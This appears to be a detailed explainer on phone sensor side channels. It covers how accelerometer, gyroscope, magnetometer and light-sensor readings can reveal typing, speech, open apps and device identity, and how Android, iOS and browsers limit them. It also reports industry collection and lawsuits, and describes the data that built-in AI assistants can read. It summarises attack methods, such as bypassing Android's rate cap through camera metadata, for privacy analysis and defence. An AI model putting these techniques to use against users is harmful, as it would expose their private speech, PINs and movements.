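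The review by Kröger and colleagues concludes that accelerometer data alone may be enough to infer a person's age, gender, health, body features, personality traits and emotional state. Some of these traits affect the readings more directly than others. Age and some illnesses change how people walk, which the sensor can detect. Personality could affect the readings only through habits, such as how much and when someone moves, and many other things affect those habits too.

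A review of this kind shows that researchers have found a connection, not that any app could make the inference about any user. A program can separate two groups of volunteers well and still be unreliable for one person. Suppose a test for a condition that affects 1% of users correctly flags 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, it would flag 90 who have the condition and 990 who don't, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would not have it. The same arithmetic applies to detecting intoxication from an unsteady walk, since most people are sober most of the time. A company that acted on such guesses could still harm the people it misjudged.

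Spreitzer and colleagues describe two well-known phone studies that used system information Android left open to apps at the time, rather than sensors. One inferred users' identity, location and diseases, and the other located users from the phone's power consumption. Neither study shows what an accelerometer can reveal.

### Activity inside the phone

A busy processor draws more current, which strengthens the magnetic field around it. The magnetometer sits centimeters away, so its readings rise and fall with the processor's workload. *MagneticSpy* (Matyunin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found this effect on 56 of the 80 phones and tablets tested, including iPhones. The same sensor chip could be affected in one model but not another, which suggests that its position and shielding matter most.

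Apps and websites use the processor in different patterns. On a Google Pixel 2 lying on a table, the program was 90% accurate at identifying which of 65 apps had just opened (chance is 1.5%). It was 90.5% accurate at identifying which of 50 popular websites had loaded (chance is 2%) in a bare browser window that stored nothing between visits. In the ordinary Chrome browser, which keeps parts of pages it has already loaded, accuracy was 75%. The Chrome figure is a better guide to everyday use.

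The attack also worked from a web page, with 87% accuracy at just 10 readings a second. It became impractical only when the researchers slowed the sensor to below one reading a second. At the time, though, a page could read the magnetometer only if the user had changed a browser setting and the page stayed visible.

Matyunin and colleagues repeated the website test on five more phones. When they trained one program on recordings from all six, it scored between 53% and 83% on each. These scores are weak evidence of how well the program would work on other phones, because its training included recordings from every phone in the test.

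The most realistic test of the program included websites that were new to it. The program had to detect visits to five popular sites among 7,500 others. When it reported one of the five, it was right 91% of the time on average, but it caught only 62% of the visits to them. It missed more than half of the visits to Google and Facebook. Detecting when an app opens is also hard. In continuous recordings, only about a quarter of the moments the program flagged as possible openings of the target app were real, though a second step could discard many of the false ones. Turning the phone also disturbs the readings, because it changes the sensor's direction relative to the Earth's magnetic field.

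In *Power-Related Side-Channel Attacks using the Android Sensor Framework*, Oberhuber, Unterguggenberger and colleagues (2025) tested 137 sensors on nine Android phones, including virtual sensors that Android computes from several physical ones. About 19% of them tracked the processor's workload with a correlation above 0.7. On a Pixel 6a, the magnetometer's correlation was 0.97. In an extreme case, a heavy workload swung the needle of a compass app by about 30 degrees.

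The researchers then tried to extract specific data. A web page can embed content from another site, but the browser normally prevents the page from reading it. Their page inferred this content from sensor readings, one pixel at a time, by making the phone's workload depend on whether the pixel was light or dark. According to the slides by Oberhuber and colleagues, this took 5 seconds per pixel with the magnetometer and was 90% accurate. With an orientation sensor, it took 10 seconds per pixel and was 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing between black and white. At the faster rate, an image of 32 by 32 pixels would take about 85 minutes.

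In another test, an app recovered individual bytes of an encryption key from 300,000 readings, but Oberhuber and colleagues could not recover a full key. For now, these two results are mainly evidence that the readings depend on the data a phone is processing as well as how busy it is. Google responded by rounding the magnetometer readings that Chrome gives to web pages.

In *Imaging Privacy Threats from an Ambient Light Sensor* (2024), Liu, Wornell and colleagues used the light sensor on an Android tablet to make coarse images of a hand touching the screen. The sensor measures only brightness, but the screen can light the hand with a known series of patterns. The hand reflects a different amount of light to the sensor for each pattern, and a program can combine the measurements into a picture. The method is slow and requires control of what the screen displays, so an app reading the light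 sensor in the background could not use it in this form.

### Which inferences are best established?

The table ranks the inferences by how well independent work supports them. Where the support is similar, the one that needs less preparation comes first.

| Inference | Support | Preparation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday activity, such as walking | Many studies and ordinary products | Little |
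| Typed digits and PINs | Several teams, with different sensors and phones | Recordings of the victim for high accuracy, or of other people for lower accuracy |
| Open apps and websites | Two teams found the magnetic effect; Matyunin and colleagues identified apps and sites | Recordings of each app or site, preferably on the same phone model |
| Repeated routes and places | Several teams, each with its own method | Earlier trips, a survey or a public map |
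| Identity of a handset | One team, with 870 Apple devices; Apple and Google both issued fixes | Almost none before the fixes |
| Age, health and personality | Reviewers list them as possible | Recordings from many people whose traits are known |
| Another site's pixels, key bytes and images of a hand | Single demonstrations | Specialized software and long or controlled measurements |

Handset identification ranks below typing only because a single team studied it. Before the fixes, it was the most practical of these inferences because it took under a second and required nothing from the user. Far more studies cover typing, but the high scores come from tests where the program had already been trained on the person's data, the person sat still, and the program either chose from a short list of answers or got several guesses.

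## What have Android, iOS and web browsers done to restrict these sensors?

Neither Android nor iOS asks the user before an app reads the accelerometer or gyroscope, though some browsers ask before a website reads motion data. Apple and Google have hidden the calibration errors that could identify individual handsets. Otherwise, they mainly limit how often an app can take readings, and Android also limits when. Android's rate cap makes it much harder to transcribe sentences from the readings, but it does little to stop an app from inferring what someone types, matching their route or recognizing speech from a short list of possibilities. A November 2026 study also found that the camera software on many phones lets apps bypass the cap.

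### Android's rules, version by version

| Android version | What changed | Effect on an app that reads the accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (2018) | Apps in the background lose access to sensors | It must be on the screen or run a visible service |
| 10 (2019) | Step counts and activity recognition need a runtime permission | None |
| 11 (2020) | Google rounds the readings | Slightly coarser readings, which hide the phone's calibration |
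| 12 (2021) | A 200 Hz cap, and a microphone switch that enforces it | It must declare a normal permission to read faster |
| 16 (2025) | Separate permissions for heart rate and similar data | None |
| 17 (2026) | New privacy rules, none for motion sensors | None |

The Android 9 rule covered every app from the start, including apps written for older versions. Google cut off background access to the microphone and camera at the same time. An app can still get around the rule by running a foreground service, but according to Google's *Behavior changes* for Android 12, it must start the service while the user has the app open, except in a few special cases.

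Android's limit on reading sensors in the background makes it harder to eavesdrop on calls. During a call, the calling app is usually the one on the screen, so another app would need a foreground service to record the phone's vibrations. But fitness and navigation apps have ordinary reasons to run one, and users can't easily tell what else those apps do with the readings.

### Consent for a step count

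Since Android 10, apps have needed the user's approval for some of the conclusions they draw from motion, such as a step count or whether the user is walking, cycling or in a vehicle. Google's *Privacy protections for physical activity in Android 10* (2019) presented the change as a way to give users more control over their fitness data.

A step count is a derived event, which means the operating system computes it from raw sensor data and gives the app only the result. The new permission restricts access to step counts but not to the raw data. Google's notes for developers list the step counter and step detector as the only built-in sensors that require the permission. Each step produces a regular bump in the accelerometer's readings, so an app that the user has denied the permission can still count steps from those readings.

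It is inconsistent to protect step counts but not accelerometer readings, which reveal more. Both show roughly how much someone walked, but accelerometer readings can also contain traces of typed digits, a person's gait and speech from the loudspeaker.

The permission still has some effect. Counting steps from raw readings takes extra programming, and the app has to stay on the screen or run a visible service. It also uses power, and Google warns developers that a sensor left running can drain the battery in a few hours. Most developers will therefore use the ready-made count and ask for permission, but a developer who wants to avoid the prompt can still count steps from the raw readings.

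### The 200 Hz cap and the microphone switch

Google says it introduced the cap in Android 12 to protect "potentially sensitive information about users". The cap applies to the accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer. Google's guide does not list the barometer or the light sensor as covered. Android has a second, more direct way to deliver readings, where the limit is usually about 50 Hz. If an app requests a rate above its limit without the necessary permission, the request fails. These limits apply only to apps built for Android 12 or later, but Google Play requires new apps and updates to be built for a fairly recent version, so the exception matters mostly for old apps and apps from other sources.

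The Android source code mirrored by the e Foundation, which makes its own version of Android, confirms that the permission to exceed the cap is a normal one. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (Ji, Wang and Zhang, 2026) calls the permission "heavily scrutinized", but the evidence it cites is a warning in Google's tools for programmers. Few apps declare the permission.

On phones that support them, Android 12 also introduced two switches that turn off the microphone and the camera for all apps. According to Google's *Explain access to more sensitive information*, apps receive a blank picture when the camera is turned off and silence when the microphone is turned off. Turning off the microphone also limits the rate of the motion sensors, even for apps that have declared the high-rate permission.

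Android's microphone switch also limits how fast apps can read the motion sensors, which is the clearest sign that Google regards a fast motion sensor as a possible microphone. Refusing the microphone to a single app does not trigger this limit, so that app can still declare the high-rate permission and read the accelerometer at full speed, typically 400 to 500 Hz.

Later versions of Android have not added restrictions on motion sensors. In Android 16, Google (2025) replaced a broad permission for body sensors with separate ones for data such as heart rate, blood oxygen and skin temperature. Google's app store policy describes these data as readings from on-body sensors, so they do not include a phone's accelerometer.

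Android 17 added a runtime permission for access to devices on the local network. Google's *Behavior changes* for that version explains that malicious apps had used unrestricted access for covert tracking and fingerprinting. Motion sensors have also allowed fingerprinting, but Google's full list of changes in Android 17 doesn't mention them. The local network rule does show that Google is willing to require the user's permission for something apps could previously use freely.

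### iPhones, browsers and GrapheneOS

iPhone apps can get at most about 100 accelerometer readings a second, half of Android's default limit, and no permission raises that limit. Kevin Elliott, an Apple engineer, confirmed this on Apple's developer forum, in the thread *Accelerometer sampling rate limits for third-party iOS apps*. He gave performance as the reason. Each reading delivered wakes up part of the app, and he described 100 wake-ups a second as near the edge of reasonable behavior. He knew of no Apple software that collected readings faster, and much of it uses 15 to 60 a second.

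Elliott attributes Apple's limit to performance, but it is stricter than the one Google introduced for privacy. A sensor sampled at 100 Hz accurately captures only vibrations below 50 Hz, well below the pitch of any ordinary adult voice.

iOS has the same inconsistency as Android over steps. An app must show the Motion & Fitness prompt before it can get a step count or the phone's estimate of whether the user is walking or driving. It can read the live accelerometer and gyroscope without a prompt.

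Apple is stricter with websites than with installed apps. iOS 12.2, which also added noise to the readings, turned off websites' access to motion sensors in Safari by default. Since iOS 13, websites have needed the user's permission. An iPhone user may see a prompt when a web page tries to read motion data, but not when an installed app does. Chrome on Android has long let websites read motion data unless the user blocks it in the settings.

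GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for privacy and security, has a switch for each app that cuts off every sensor not covered by another permission, including the accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer and barometer. Unlike Android's activity permission, this switch blocks the raw sensor data. The app then receives zeros or no readings, and the user gets a notification that it tried to read a sensor. GrapheneOS leaves access on by default to keep ordinary apps working, but users can change the default for newly installed apps.

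Google's own Android lets users turn these sensors off only for all apps at once. Google's *Sensors off* describes a switch, available since Android 10, that cuts off the camera, the microphone and the ordinary sensors for every app. Google provides it mainly for testing, users have to enable the phone's developer options to find it, and manufacturers can remove it. It is impractical for everyday use because the operating system loses the readings too, which stops features such as automatic screen rotation from working.

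### What a rate cap achieves

Most voices have a pitch above 100 Hz, the limit of what a 200 Hz sensor captures accurately. A voice also contains overtones at multiples of its pitch, and their relative strength helps distinguish vowels. A voice with a pitch of 190 Hz, for example, has overtones at 380 and 570 Hz. The table shows where each would appear at three sampling rates, based on the aliasing formula.

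| True frequency | Sampled at 1,000 Hz | Sampled at 500 Hz | Sampled at 200 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 Hz | 190 Hz | 190 Hz | 10 Hz |
| 380 Hz | 380 Hz | 120 Hz | 20 Hz |
| 570 Hz | 430 Hz | 70 Hz | 30 Hz |

At 1,000 Hz, the pitch and the first overtone appear at their true frequencies, and all three tones are easy to separate. At 200 Hz, all three appear close together at the bottom of the range, where they mix with the user's hand movements. A voice with a pitch of 210 Hz would produce the same three false tones. Higher overtones fall in the same narrow range and add to the confusion.

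A 200 Hz sensor still records roughly how long a word lasts and how its strength rises and falls. Ji and colleagues explain that this is enough for closed-set recognition. Recognizing a sentence requires following the overtones as they change from one sound to the next, over periods of about 25 milliseconds, in which a 200 Hz sensor takes only five readings.

Results from the phone's own loudspeaker fit this explanation. Ba and colleagues still recognized 64% of spoken digits when sampling at 200 Hz, and the Spearphone team sampled at only about 120 Hz in its test on a list of 58 words. In *Watch the Rhythm* (2024), Yao, Liu and colleagues went down to 5 Hz. Readings at that rate can't follow the pitch of a voice, but they can still vary more when the loudspeaker is loud than when it is silent, so they could contain traces of a sound's rhythm.

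Android also uses that rate by default, and Google's guide describes it as suitable for detecting when the user turns the screen. The standard setting for games is about 50 Hz. The 200 Hz cap is therefore well above what these common uses need, and even at the slowest standard setting, the readings may still contain traces of sound.

Accuracy on whole sentences falls much further. Ji and colleagues recorded gyroscope readings at 800 to 1,000 Hz while phones played sentences at full volume, then removed samples to imitate slower sensors. They trained a separate recognizer for each rate.

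| Gyroscope readings per second | Words recognized correctly |
|---|---|
| 800–1,000 | 52.1% |
| 400–499 | 32.4% |
| 160–200 | 2.3% |

The researchers conclude that a 200 Hz cap prevents apps from recovering continuous speech this way. That is true of their recognizer, but a better one might recover more. For one sentence on one phone, they estimate that readings at 200 Hz could still carry about a quarter as much information as full-rate readings. They also used only the gyroscope. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two motion sensors at 500 Hz, the accelerometer picked up sentences considerably better, so it could also retain more information at 200 Hz.

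The 32.4% in the middle row also matters, because an app can typically get 400 to 500 Hz by declaring Android's normal permission. The cap's protection against transcription therefore depends on a permission that the user never sees.

The cap makes little difference to most inferences other than speech. Aviv and colleagues inferred PINs and unlock patterns from an accelerometer that delivered at most about 62 readings a second. Matyunin and colleagues' attack, which inferred activity inside the phone, still worked from a web page at 10 readings a second. Fingerprinting a handset took fewer than 100 readings in total, so only changing the readings could stop it. Walking, driving and turning are slower movements, so a cap low enough to hide them would make the sensor useless for most ordinary purposes.

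### The camera as a second route

A phone's camera uses gyroscope readings to correct for shaky hands by shifting the lens or the picture. On many phones, the camera software also includes these readings in the technical data that accompanies each frame, and any app with the camera permission can receive that data.

Ji and colleagues looked for such readings on 50 Android phones released between 2020 and 2026 and found them on 37. On 26 phones, the readings came faster than 200 a second, with 20 phones delivering 400 to 500 and six delivering 800 to 1,000. The six fastest all came out in 2025 or 2026, and their rates are about twice what an app can get from the ordinary sensor interface even with the high-rate permission.

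The study found the problem in phones from several manufacturers, but its sample doesn't show how common the problem is among phones in use. Vivo and its iQOO brand made 19 of the 50 phones and 14 of the 26 that exceeded the cap. Three of the four Samsung phones delivered only about 30 readings a second this way, while the fourth and both Google Pixels delivered none.

The researchers recorded both streams simultaneously on the six fastest phones to find out whether the camera data came from the same sensor. Every reading from the ordinary interface matched one in the camera data in time and, after converting units, almost exactly in value. The camera data contained two to five times as many readings.

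Four of these six phones have Android's microphone and camera switches, while the other two, from Xiaomi and its Redmi brand, have neither. On all four, turning off the microphone slowed the ordinary motion readings to about 200 a second but did not affect the gyroscope readings in the camera data. Turning off the camera replaced the picture with a blank image, but the gyroscope readings continued at full speed.

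Opening the camera also gave other apps faster gyroscope readings, because apps share the same gyroscope and the camera switches it to a higher rate. On five of the six phones, a second app with neither the camera permission nor the high-rate permission then received 400 to 500 readings a second through the ordinary interface. It should have received about 200.

The 52.1% accuracy was measured under favorable conditions. Each phone lay on a rigid table with its back camera open and played 816 audiobook sentences at full volume. But the recognizer had not been trained on the voices or on real readings from any phone. It got between 45.0% and 61.8% of the words right on individual phones. A faster gyroscope didn't always give a better result. A Redmi phone at 799 Hz reached 55.3%, while a Vivo phone at 959 Hz reached 45.0%.

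Accuracy fell to 45.7% with the phone in someone's hand. With the phone on a table, it fell to 34.7% at 80% volume and 19.2% at 60%. Many people keep the volume below the maximum, so the practical threat is smaller than readers might expect from the headline figure.

The recognizer was also worse at the words that carry most of the meaning. At full volume, it recognized 68.1% of short grammatical words, such as articles and prepositions, but only 39.9% of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Correcting the transcripts with a language model raised the second figure to 53.2% and overall word accuracy to 60.1%. Even without those corrections, a reader could often guess the original. One transcript that scored 50% was "i ll be glad to sty sir she replied", where the speaker had said "try" instead of "sty" and "he" instead of "she".

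The attack works only while the camera is open and the loudspeaker is playing speech, such as when someone shows a document on a video call or uses a camera app during a speakerphone call. Android displays an icon while an app uses the camera, but the user would expect to see it in both cases.

An app that carries a call already has the other person's voice, so it gains nothing from reading the gyroscope. The danger comes from a different app, or from third-party software inside the calling app, such as a component that adds virtual backgrounds. As in the earlier loudspeaker attacks, only the other person's voice leaks. A user who turns off the microphone to mute their own voice would have little reason to suspect the leak.

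Google applied its cap, its permission and its microphone switch to the ordinary sensor interface, but manufacturers passed the same sensor's readings to apps through the camera, where those limits didn't apply. In Android 10, Google had put camera details that could identify a device behind the camera permission. The camera permission doesn't protect these readings, because the apps that have it are the ones that receive them, and a user who grants it expects to share only pictures.

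Ji and colleagues propose that Android remove manufacturers' additions from the camera data that ordinary apps receive. If Android passes on motion readings with the pictures, they argue, the same cap, permission and switches should apply. Android can't simply slow down the existing readings, because manufacturers package them in different formats. It would also have to stop one app's use of the camera from raising the rate for others. They say iOS already keeps its camera's gyroscope readings inside the operating system.

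Google's *Sensors off* switch might block the camera route too, because it closes the camera instead of sending a blank picture, but Ji and colleagues did not test it. They informed the affected manufacturers and report no reply, and none appears to have responded publicly by early December 2026.

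## Who collects this data outside the laboratory?

Measurements show that many popular apps read these sensors, often for no obvious reason. Companies draw conclusions about people from the readings to detect fraud, and lawsuits allege that an insurer used them to score drivers. It is unknown whether anyone outside a laboratory recovers speech or typing from the readings, partly because the usual ways of monitoring apps can't detect it.

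### How many apps read the sensors?

Android doesn't show users which apps are reading the motion sensors. In *ARMOUR US*, Long, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe an app, ARMOUR, that detects this use indirectly. When several apps read the same sensor, Android gives all of them readings at the fastest rate any of them requested. ARMOUR requests readings at the slowest rate the phone allows, so if its readings speed up, another app must be using the sensor.

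ARMOUR doesn't need to examine an app's code, so developers can't avoid detection by scrambling the code. It detected all 50 apps, such as compasses and vibration meters, that certainly use sensors, and it raised no false alarms in ten half-hour runs with no other app open. It reveals which sensor an app reads, when and how fast, but not what the app does with the readings.

The researchers then tested 1,398 of the most popular apps on Google Play in the United States, one at a time. A script opened each app, left it on the screen for 15 seconds without touching anything, and moved it to the background for another 15. The table gives the share of apps that read each sensor.

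| Sensor | Samsung Galaxy S9, Android 10 | OnePlus Nord N200, Android 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | 45.7% | 39.8% |
| Gyroscope | 34.0% | 34.7% |
| Magnetometer | 25.7% | 22.9% |
| At least one of the three | 46.1% | 41.7% |
| All three | 22.2% | 21.5% |

A racing game that the player steers by tilting the phone has a clear reason to read the sensors. The reason is less clear for books and reference apps, yet more than half of them read the accelerometer and gyroscope. Long and colleagues also picked 150 apps at random from their whole collection and found no explanation of sensor use in the apps or on their Google Play pages. This is limited evidence of secrecy, because probably fewer than half of those 150 apps read a sensor at all, and the researchers don't mention checking privacy policies.

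On the OnePlus phone, 168 of the 583 apps that read a sensor (28.8%) also did so in the background, generally at a lower rate. Fifteen seconds is too short to show long-term monitoring, which is how Long and colleagues describe this. They also don't report how many of these apps were running the visible service that Android requires for background access. More than 50 apps kept reading sensors on the OnePlus after the researchers closed them. The same apps did not do so on a Google Pixel 3, so OnePlus's changes to Android may be the cause.

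The totals are probably too low, because nobody touched the apps during the test and many never got past a welcome or login page. The researchers used 35 of the apps by hand for five minutes each. Five of the 17 apps that had not read a sensor in the automated test now did so, and 14 of the 18 that had read one showed additional sensor use, most often when the user logged in.

### Did Android's rate cap change what apps do?

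The two phones also provide a rough test of the cap that Android 12 introduced. Among apps that read the accelerometer, 20.0% used the phone's top rate of 416 Hz on Android 10, but only 0.8% did on Android 12. For the gyroscope, the share fell from 25.5% to 0.4%. For the magnetometer, whose top rate of 100 Hz is below the cap, the share barely changed, from 34.5% to 32.0%.

The researchers changed both the phone and the Android version, so the phone could account for some of the difference. But both phones had the same top rates, and the magnetometer figures suggest that the apps otherwise behaved much the same on each. The cap is by far the most likely reason for such a large drop.

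Few developers seem to have needed the higher rate. Of the 128 apps that had used it on Android 10, only five declared the permission needed to keep it on Android 12. On the OnePlus phone, though, about 21% of apps still used 206 Hz, the highest rate available without the permission.

Long and colleagues see the extra 6 Hz as a sign that manufacturers can bypass Google's limit. A simpler explanation may be that the sensor has no sampling rate closer to 200 Hz, since 206 is close to half of 416. Either way, the extra 3% makes almost no difference to what the readings reveal.

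### Advertisements and web pages

Many apps display advertisements as small web pages, and on Android the code in an advertisement can read the motion sensors too. Diamantaris, Moustakas and colleagues (2021), in *This Sneaky Piggy Went to the Android Ad Market*, looked for advertisements that do this in 4,478 apps over eight months. They recorded requests from web code and requests to the phone's sensors, so they could tell an advertisement from the app that displayed it.

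In the main test, 11 apps displayed advertisements that read motion data. In ten of those apps, readings went to DoubleVerify, a company that measures how well advertisers' campaigns perform. The researchers also tested 200 apps through connections in five other countries and found similar advertisements in all five. One advertisement, from a large phone company, read the sensors even if the user never touched it.

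Eleven apps out of 4,478 is about one in 400, so advertisements seem to account for only a small part of the collection. The true number could be higher, because each run captured only the advertisements shown that day. The researchers also could not tell where some of the readings went, because of scrambled code.

DoubleVerify did not explain in its policies why it collected motion data. Diamantaris and colleagues suggest that it was checking for bots. This is plausible because a phone in someone's hand is never quite still, while a program imitating a phone may supply no movement. They could not confirm this or rule out a more invasive purpose.

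In *The Web's Sixth Sense* (2018), Das and colleagues found website scripts that read phone sensors and showed how sites could use the readings to track a phone without storing anything on it. Safari now asks iPhone users for permission first, so the finding matters mainly for Android.

### Marketing and fraud detection

Much of the unexplained sensor use may come from code that app developers did not write. Long and colleagues noticed that many apps briefly read all three sensors at startup, at the highest rate available. They examined the code of some of these apps and traced the pattern to AppsFlyer, a marketing company that helps developers learn which advertisements bring in users. AppsFlyer's software records the sensors for half a second and turns the readings into a short code for matching users or devices. About 49% of the apps that read sensors included this software.

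This could explain why an app for reading books uses a gyroscope. Half a second of readings is too short to capture a sentence or a password, but it may be enough to help recognize a phone. Long and colleagues did not test how reliably AppsFlyer's code does that, and the code's presence in an app doesn't prove that it ran.

About 6% of the sensor-reading apps included PayPal's fraud detection code. While it runs, this code takes about 20 readings a second, saves them and sends them to a remote server. Movement can help distinguish an account's owner from a thief or a bot. Long and colleagues report that finance apps use sensor data to authenticate users and track devices, and in their test, 67% of finance apps read all three sensors.

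Fraud detection protects customers, but it uses sensor data to recognize phones and people, and companies can track people the same way. A user can't tell from the phone whether a company is collecting the data to detect fraud or to track people, or whether it later uses the stored readings for something else.

Some advertisements use motion data simply to detect when a user shakes the phone. Long and colleagues found one on the Chinese video platform Bilibili that opened the shopping app Taobao in response to a shake. Small involuntary hand movements could count as a shake, so the ad could open Taobao even if the user hadn't noticed the instruction to shake. Taobao then continued to read the accelerometer and gyroscope, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

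### Scoring drivers

In January 2025, Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data company, Arity, over software they had placed in other companies' apps, including Life360 and Fuel Rewards. According to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), the state alleges that Arity paid app developers millions of dollars to include the software. Arity allegedly chose apps that already used location so that users would not notice the additional collection. The state says the companies captured data every 15 seconds or less and built a database on the driving of more than 45 million Americans.

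The software allegedly collected accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer and location data. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the complaint also describes records of speeding, hard braking and distracted driving. Texas claims that Allstate used the data in its own underwriting and sold it to other insurers, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025). Insurers then allegedly used it to raise premiums or deny coverage.

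Location data alone would reveal a car's route and approximate speed. An accelerometer also measures sudden braking directly, and a gyroscope can register that someone has picked up the phone.

A phone's movement doesn't reveal who is driving, because a passenger's phone records the same hard braking as the driver's. People suing over the same software in a federal court in Illinois say it had no reliable way to tell whether someone was driving, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Allstate Narrows Privacy Case Over Driver Data Collection* (2026). If they are right, some people may have poor driving records because of trips they took as passengers.

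No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Texas sued under its data broker and insurance laws and its data privacy law, which it had not used in court before. On 10 April 2025, a Texas judge removed two defendants, the parent company Allstate Corp. and Arity 875 LLC, which developed the software. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) says they were removed because they lacked sufficient ties to Texas, so the ruling did not address how they collected the data.

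Texas appealed the decision on Arity 875. At a hearing on 21 May 2026, the company's lawyer argued that the state should have sued in Illinois, and the judges appeared divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Other companies in the group may still have to answer the claims in Texas. In *State of Texas v. Arity 875, LLC* (2025), a routine December filing, the Office of the Attorney General of Texas still listed three Allstate insurers and two other Arity companies as defendants.

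The Illinois case has gone further. On 3 March 2026, the judge dismissed some claims but allowed others to proceed, including claims under wiretapping, credit reporting and consumer protection laws, as The National Law Review (2026) reports. At this stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would be enough to win. He agreed with the companies that the complaint lacked information about what the plaintiffs paid before and after the alleged use of their data, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate can’t delete class action over alleged secret app tracking*. The plaintiffs have therefore not yet shown that their premiums rose because of the software.

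### Is anyone recovering speech or typing?

None of these measurements or lawsuits documents a company or criminal recovering speech or typed text from motion sensors, but they probably would not have revealed it if it had happened. ARMOUR detects that an app is reading a sensor but cannot determine why. Diamantaris and colleagues followed readings to DoubleVerify's servers but could not observe what happened to them there. Long and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not yet checked commercial apps for the attacks demonstrated in laboratories.

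It would be difficult to check whether an app uses sensor readings to infer private information. If an app steals a phone's serial number, a researcher can search the app's internet traffic for that number. Accelerometer readings do not contain the digits a user types, so a program has to infer them, and it can do so on a company's server. An app that sends readings to detect fraud could therefore look exactly like one that sends them to infer PINs, and even a complete analysis of the app's code might not show which it is.

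Users have even less information about who collects this data. Android displays no icon when an app reads the accelerometer. Long and colleagues found that existing privacy apps that track camera and microphone use can't monitor permission-free sensors. Someone whose PIN has been stolen would also have little reason to suspect a motion sensor.

How much comfort to take from the lack of known cases depends on how likely a case would be to come to light. If $p$ is the probability that such spying is happening and $d$ is the probability that someone would have detected it by now, then the probability that it is happening undetected, given that nobody has found it, is

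$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 10%. Finding nothing would reduce the probability to about 1% if detection were 90% likely, but only to about 9.5% if detection were 5% likely. These numbers are illustrative, but with today's methods, the chance of detection is probably closer to 5% than to 90%.

Long and colleagues found that almost no popular apps took readings through the ordinary sensor interface at the rates researchers have needed to transcribe sentences. This is some reassurance about speech, but less about typing, which researchers have inferred at rates well below the cap. The test also covered only popular apps, and someone spying on a particular person could use an obscure one.

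## Which phone data do built-in AI assistants read today?

Gemini, Google's own assistant on Android, can use the screen's contents, data stored by apps, the phone's location and sound from its microphone. The best evidence of access to movement data is for labels such as "in a vehicle", which Android's system software derives from motion and Google's services use. Assistants that users install themselves get much less data today. A European decision of July 2026 will give them access to much of what Gemini has, if the user agrees.

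### What Gemini can read

The fullest official description of what Google's AI services get from Android comes from a competition case. The European Commission had to describe this access before ordering Google to share Android's features with rivals. Apps can store data on the phone in a central index, which Google's services search without going through each app. Google's services also combine the contents of the screen with "device sensor data such as location signals" to make unprompted suggestions. Magic Cue, for example, can bring up a flight number when the user's partner asks about it in a message. The Commission uses the term "ambient data" for a continuous feed from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers, and says rivals must get the same access to it as Google.

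In May 2026, Google added Gemini Intelligence, which operates other apps for the user. It can take details from photos and past emails, for instance to find out which textbooks a course requires and put them in a shopping cart (Kashif, 2026, *Gemini Wants To Take Over Your Android Phone*). Google said most of these features would be off until the user turned them on. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Gemini also has automatic access to phone dialing and messaging data that competing assistants had no equivalent way to get.

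The Commission doesn't name motion sensors in its description. But it gives its lists of sensors as examples, so the omission doesn't show whether Gemini receives motion data.

Some processing happens on the phone. RESONEO's *How your Google phone tracks you to "serve you better"* (2026), a consultancy's analysis of Google's app code and the AI models stored on phones, describes dictation that works without sending anything to a server. The phone compares the user's voice with a list of names and words taken from contacts, the calendar, installed apps and the keyboard. This finding about dictation can't be extended to everything Gemini does. For a task that involves another company, such as ordering dinner, the phone has to send out at least the order.

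### Raw streams and derived events

An agent can learn about movement from raw accelerometer data or from derived events such as step counts. According to RESONEO, Android's system layers regularly assemble a snapshot of the user's situation, even with the screen off. The snapshot has ten parts, including location, headphones, network, battery level, weather and physical activity. The system derives physical activity from the motion sensors and reports it as still, on foot, running, cycling or in a vehicle. Google's assistant can then adapt its answers, for example by switching to voice alone in a car.

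The two forms differ enormously in how much they contain. At 200 readings a second on three axes, an accelerometer produces

$$200 \times 3 \times 3600 = 2{,}160{,}000$$

numbers an hour. If the system updated the activity label every minute, it would produce 60 labels in the same hour, each one of five possible words. An agent that keeps the numbers can search them again later, for typed digits for example, which it could never recover from the word "still".

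Labels can still reveal a lot when they accumulate. According to RESONEO, another model on the phone divides the day into trips and stops. It uses positions from GPS, Wi-Fi and mobile networks, distinguishes 13 ways of traveling and ranks up to ten likely places for each stop. It also uses altitude to choose between two businesses on different floors of the same building. The system draws a virtual boundary around places the user visits often, so it can prepare an action when the user arrives or leaves. After a few weeks, such a record could show where someone lives and works and which evenings they go to the gym. An hour of raw accelerometer readings would usually reveal less about them.

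Google treats sound similarly. RESONEO found a model that can score 527 kinds of sound. The app acts on 45 of them, including a smoke alarm, a crying baby and a cough. A label like "cough" contains no speech, but it may reveal something about the user's health.

RESONEO worked from code and files, and it reconstructed its accounts of a commute and a trip to the gym rather than recording a phone in use. Code can show what software is built to do, but it is weaker evidence of how often the software runs, on which phones, and which of the labels reach Gemini.

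Other developers can get labels too, through Google's Awareness API, which covers time, location, activity, nearby Bluetooth beacons and whether headphones are plugged in. An app can request the current situation or an alert when a chosen situation occurs, such as the user starting to walk. With the user's permission, an installed agent could use the API to get activity labels without processing any motion readings itself.

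An agent could also get step data from another app, and so find out how far someone walked last week without reading a sensor. ACT, a trade association for app developers, raised this possibility in its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026), using a health tracker as its example. If the tracker keeps its records in Android's central index, any AI service that can search the index might be able to read them. The Commission's final decision allows this only if both the app and the user have chosen to share the data.

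### ChatGPT and other installed assistants

Kleidermacher and Liderman, who both work on Android's security and privacy at Google, write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026) that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. Android runs these apps in sandboxes, so they can't access other apps' data unless Android grants an exception.

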